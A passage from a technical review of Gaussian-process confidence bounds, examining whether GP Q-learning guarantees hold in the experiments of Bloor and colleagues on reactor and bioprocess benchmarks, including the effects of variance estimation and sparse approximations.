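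Using the theory for design and a smaller constant in practice can reasonably be defended. A rule that always samples where σ_n is largest does not use w, so a loose width cannot affect it. The theory also shows how quickly the regularisation should grow and why an agent has to return to neglected actions. An engineer who wants good average performance can tune w on similar problems, as Srinivas and colleagues did when they divided w² by 5.

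For a safety limit, however, the decision depends directly on the constant. Suppose the predicted temperature is 0.5 below the limit and σ_n is 0.1. The action is acceptable if w = 3 but not if w = 7.5. An engineer who claims that the limit will hold with probability 99.9% needs a justified value of w, and knowing the correct growth rate is not enough to determine it.

Tests could justify a smaller width, but they would have to be extensive. Checking held-out observations from one run measures average coverage near the data, whereas a uniform bound fails if the error is too large anywhere. Each test therefore requires a new data set and a check over the whole domain. Even if no test fails, it takes about 3,000 independent tests to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. Running that many is feasible in a simulator but not with real reactors.

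### Learning Q-functions from experiments

Bloor and colleagues prove a uniform bound for GP Q-learning, but the algorithm they test on simulated processes also falls outside their theorem. The theorem assumes a fixed kernel and target variances assigned before each outcome is observed. The tested algorithm refits the kernel after every episode and estimates the variances from the residuals, the differences between each target and a prediction made from the other targets. The noise in a target can therefore affect how much weight that target gets. If an agent assigned larger variances to unusually low targets, it would give them less weight and its estimates would be too high.

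The theorem's proof allows a partial fix. If the agent chooses among A sets of variances that each satisfy the theorem's conditions, the bound can hold for all of them at once, with 2 log(2Hn²A/δ) replacing 2 log(2Hn²/δ) in the width. A thousand sets add only 13.8 under the square root. The fix does not cover refitting the kernel or estimating a variance from the target's own outcome.

The width is also too large for the number of experiments they have in mind. Consider the best case for a task with 20 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, in which all 300 episodes visit the same state-action pair at each step. When h steps remain, the noise scale that always holds is h/2, and the noise term allows an error of at least

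(h/(2√300)) √(2 log(2 × 20 × 300²/0.05)) ≈ 0.17h,

whatever variance the agent assigns. Summed over the 20 steps, this is 36, but values at the first step cannot exceed 20. The calculation leaves out the information gain, the cover and B, all of which widen the bound. A smaller known noise scale would help, but without one the guarantee gives no information after 300 episodes.

The algorithm itself performs well. Bloor and colleagues test it on five benchmarks with 8 to 20 steps, including a chemical reactor and a bioprocess, running each method 30 times. They measure regret relative to the best return that any method found and count how many of 15 thresholds each run reaches. Their method reaches 69% of the thresholds within 150 episodes and 77% within 300. Of the ten or so baselines, only a deep-learning method does as well, and it needs 2,000 episodes. On the reactor, estimating a separate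 variance for each target gives a final return of 0.059, compared with 0.007 for a constant variance tuned to the task.

These results show that the algorithm learns good policies from few experiments, but not that its posterior bounds the error in its estimate of Q*. The true optimum of the benchmarks is unknown, and a policy can earn a high return even if the estimate is badly wrong for actions it never takes. The true values can be computed in the two small synthetic tasks. In one of them, using a separate variance for each target halves the error where transitions are almost free of noise, compared with fitting a single noise level. This comparison measures accuracy, but the study does not report how often the error exceeds a given multiple of σ_n.

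Exact refitting takes time cubic in the number of episodes, so the experiments also include a sparse version that summarises the data through 256 inducing points. It remains the fastest learner over 600 episodes in all but one of the harder versions of two benchmarks, but the theorem does not cover it. A sparse approximation can make σ_n too small. The simplest approximation replaces k(z, z′) with k(z, u)k(u, z′)/k(u, u) for a single inducing point u. If k(z, z) = k(u, u) = 1 and k(z, u) = 0.1, the approximate standard deviation at z is 0.1 before the agent has any data, when it should be 1. Better approximations add the missing variance back, but they also change the posterior mean, so a valid bound needs another term for the approximation error. Discarding observations without looking at their values is safer. The remaining data still have an exact posterior, so the bound stays valid, but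 σ_n is larger.
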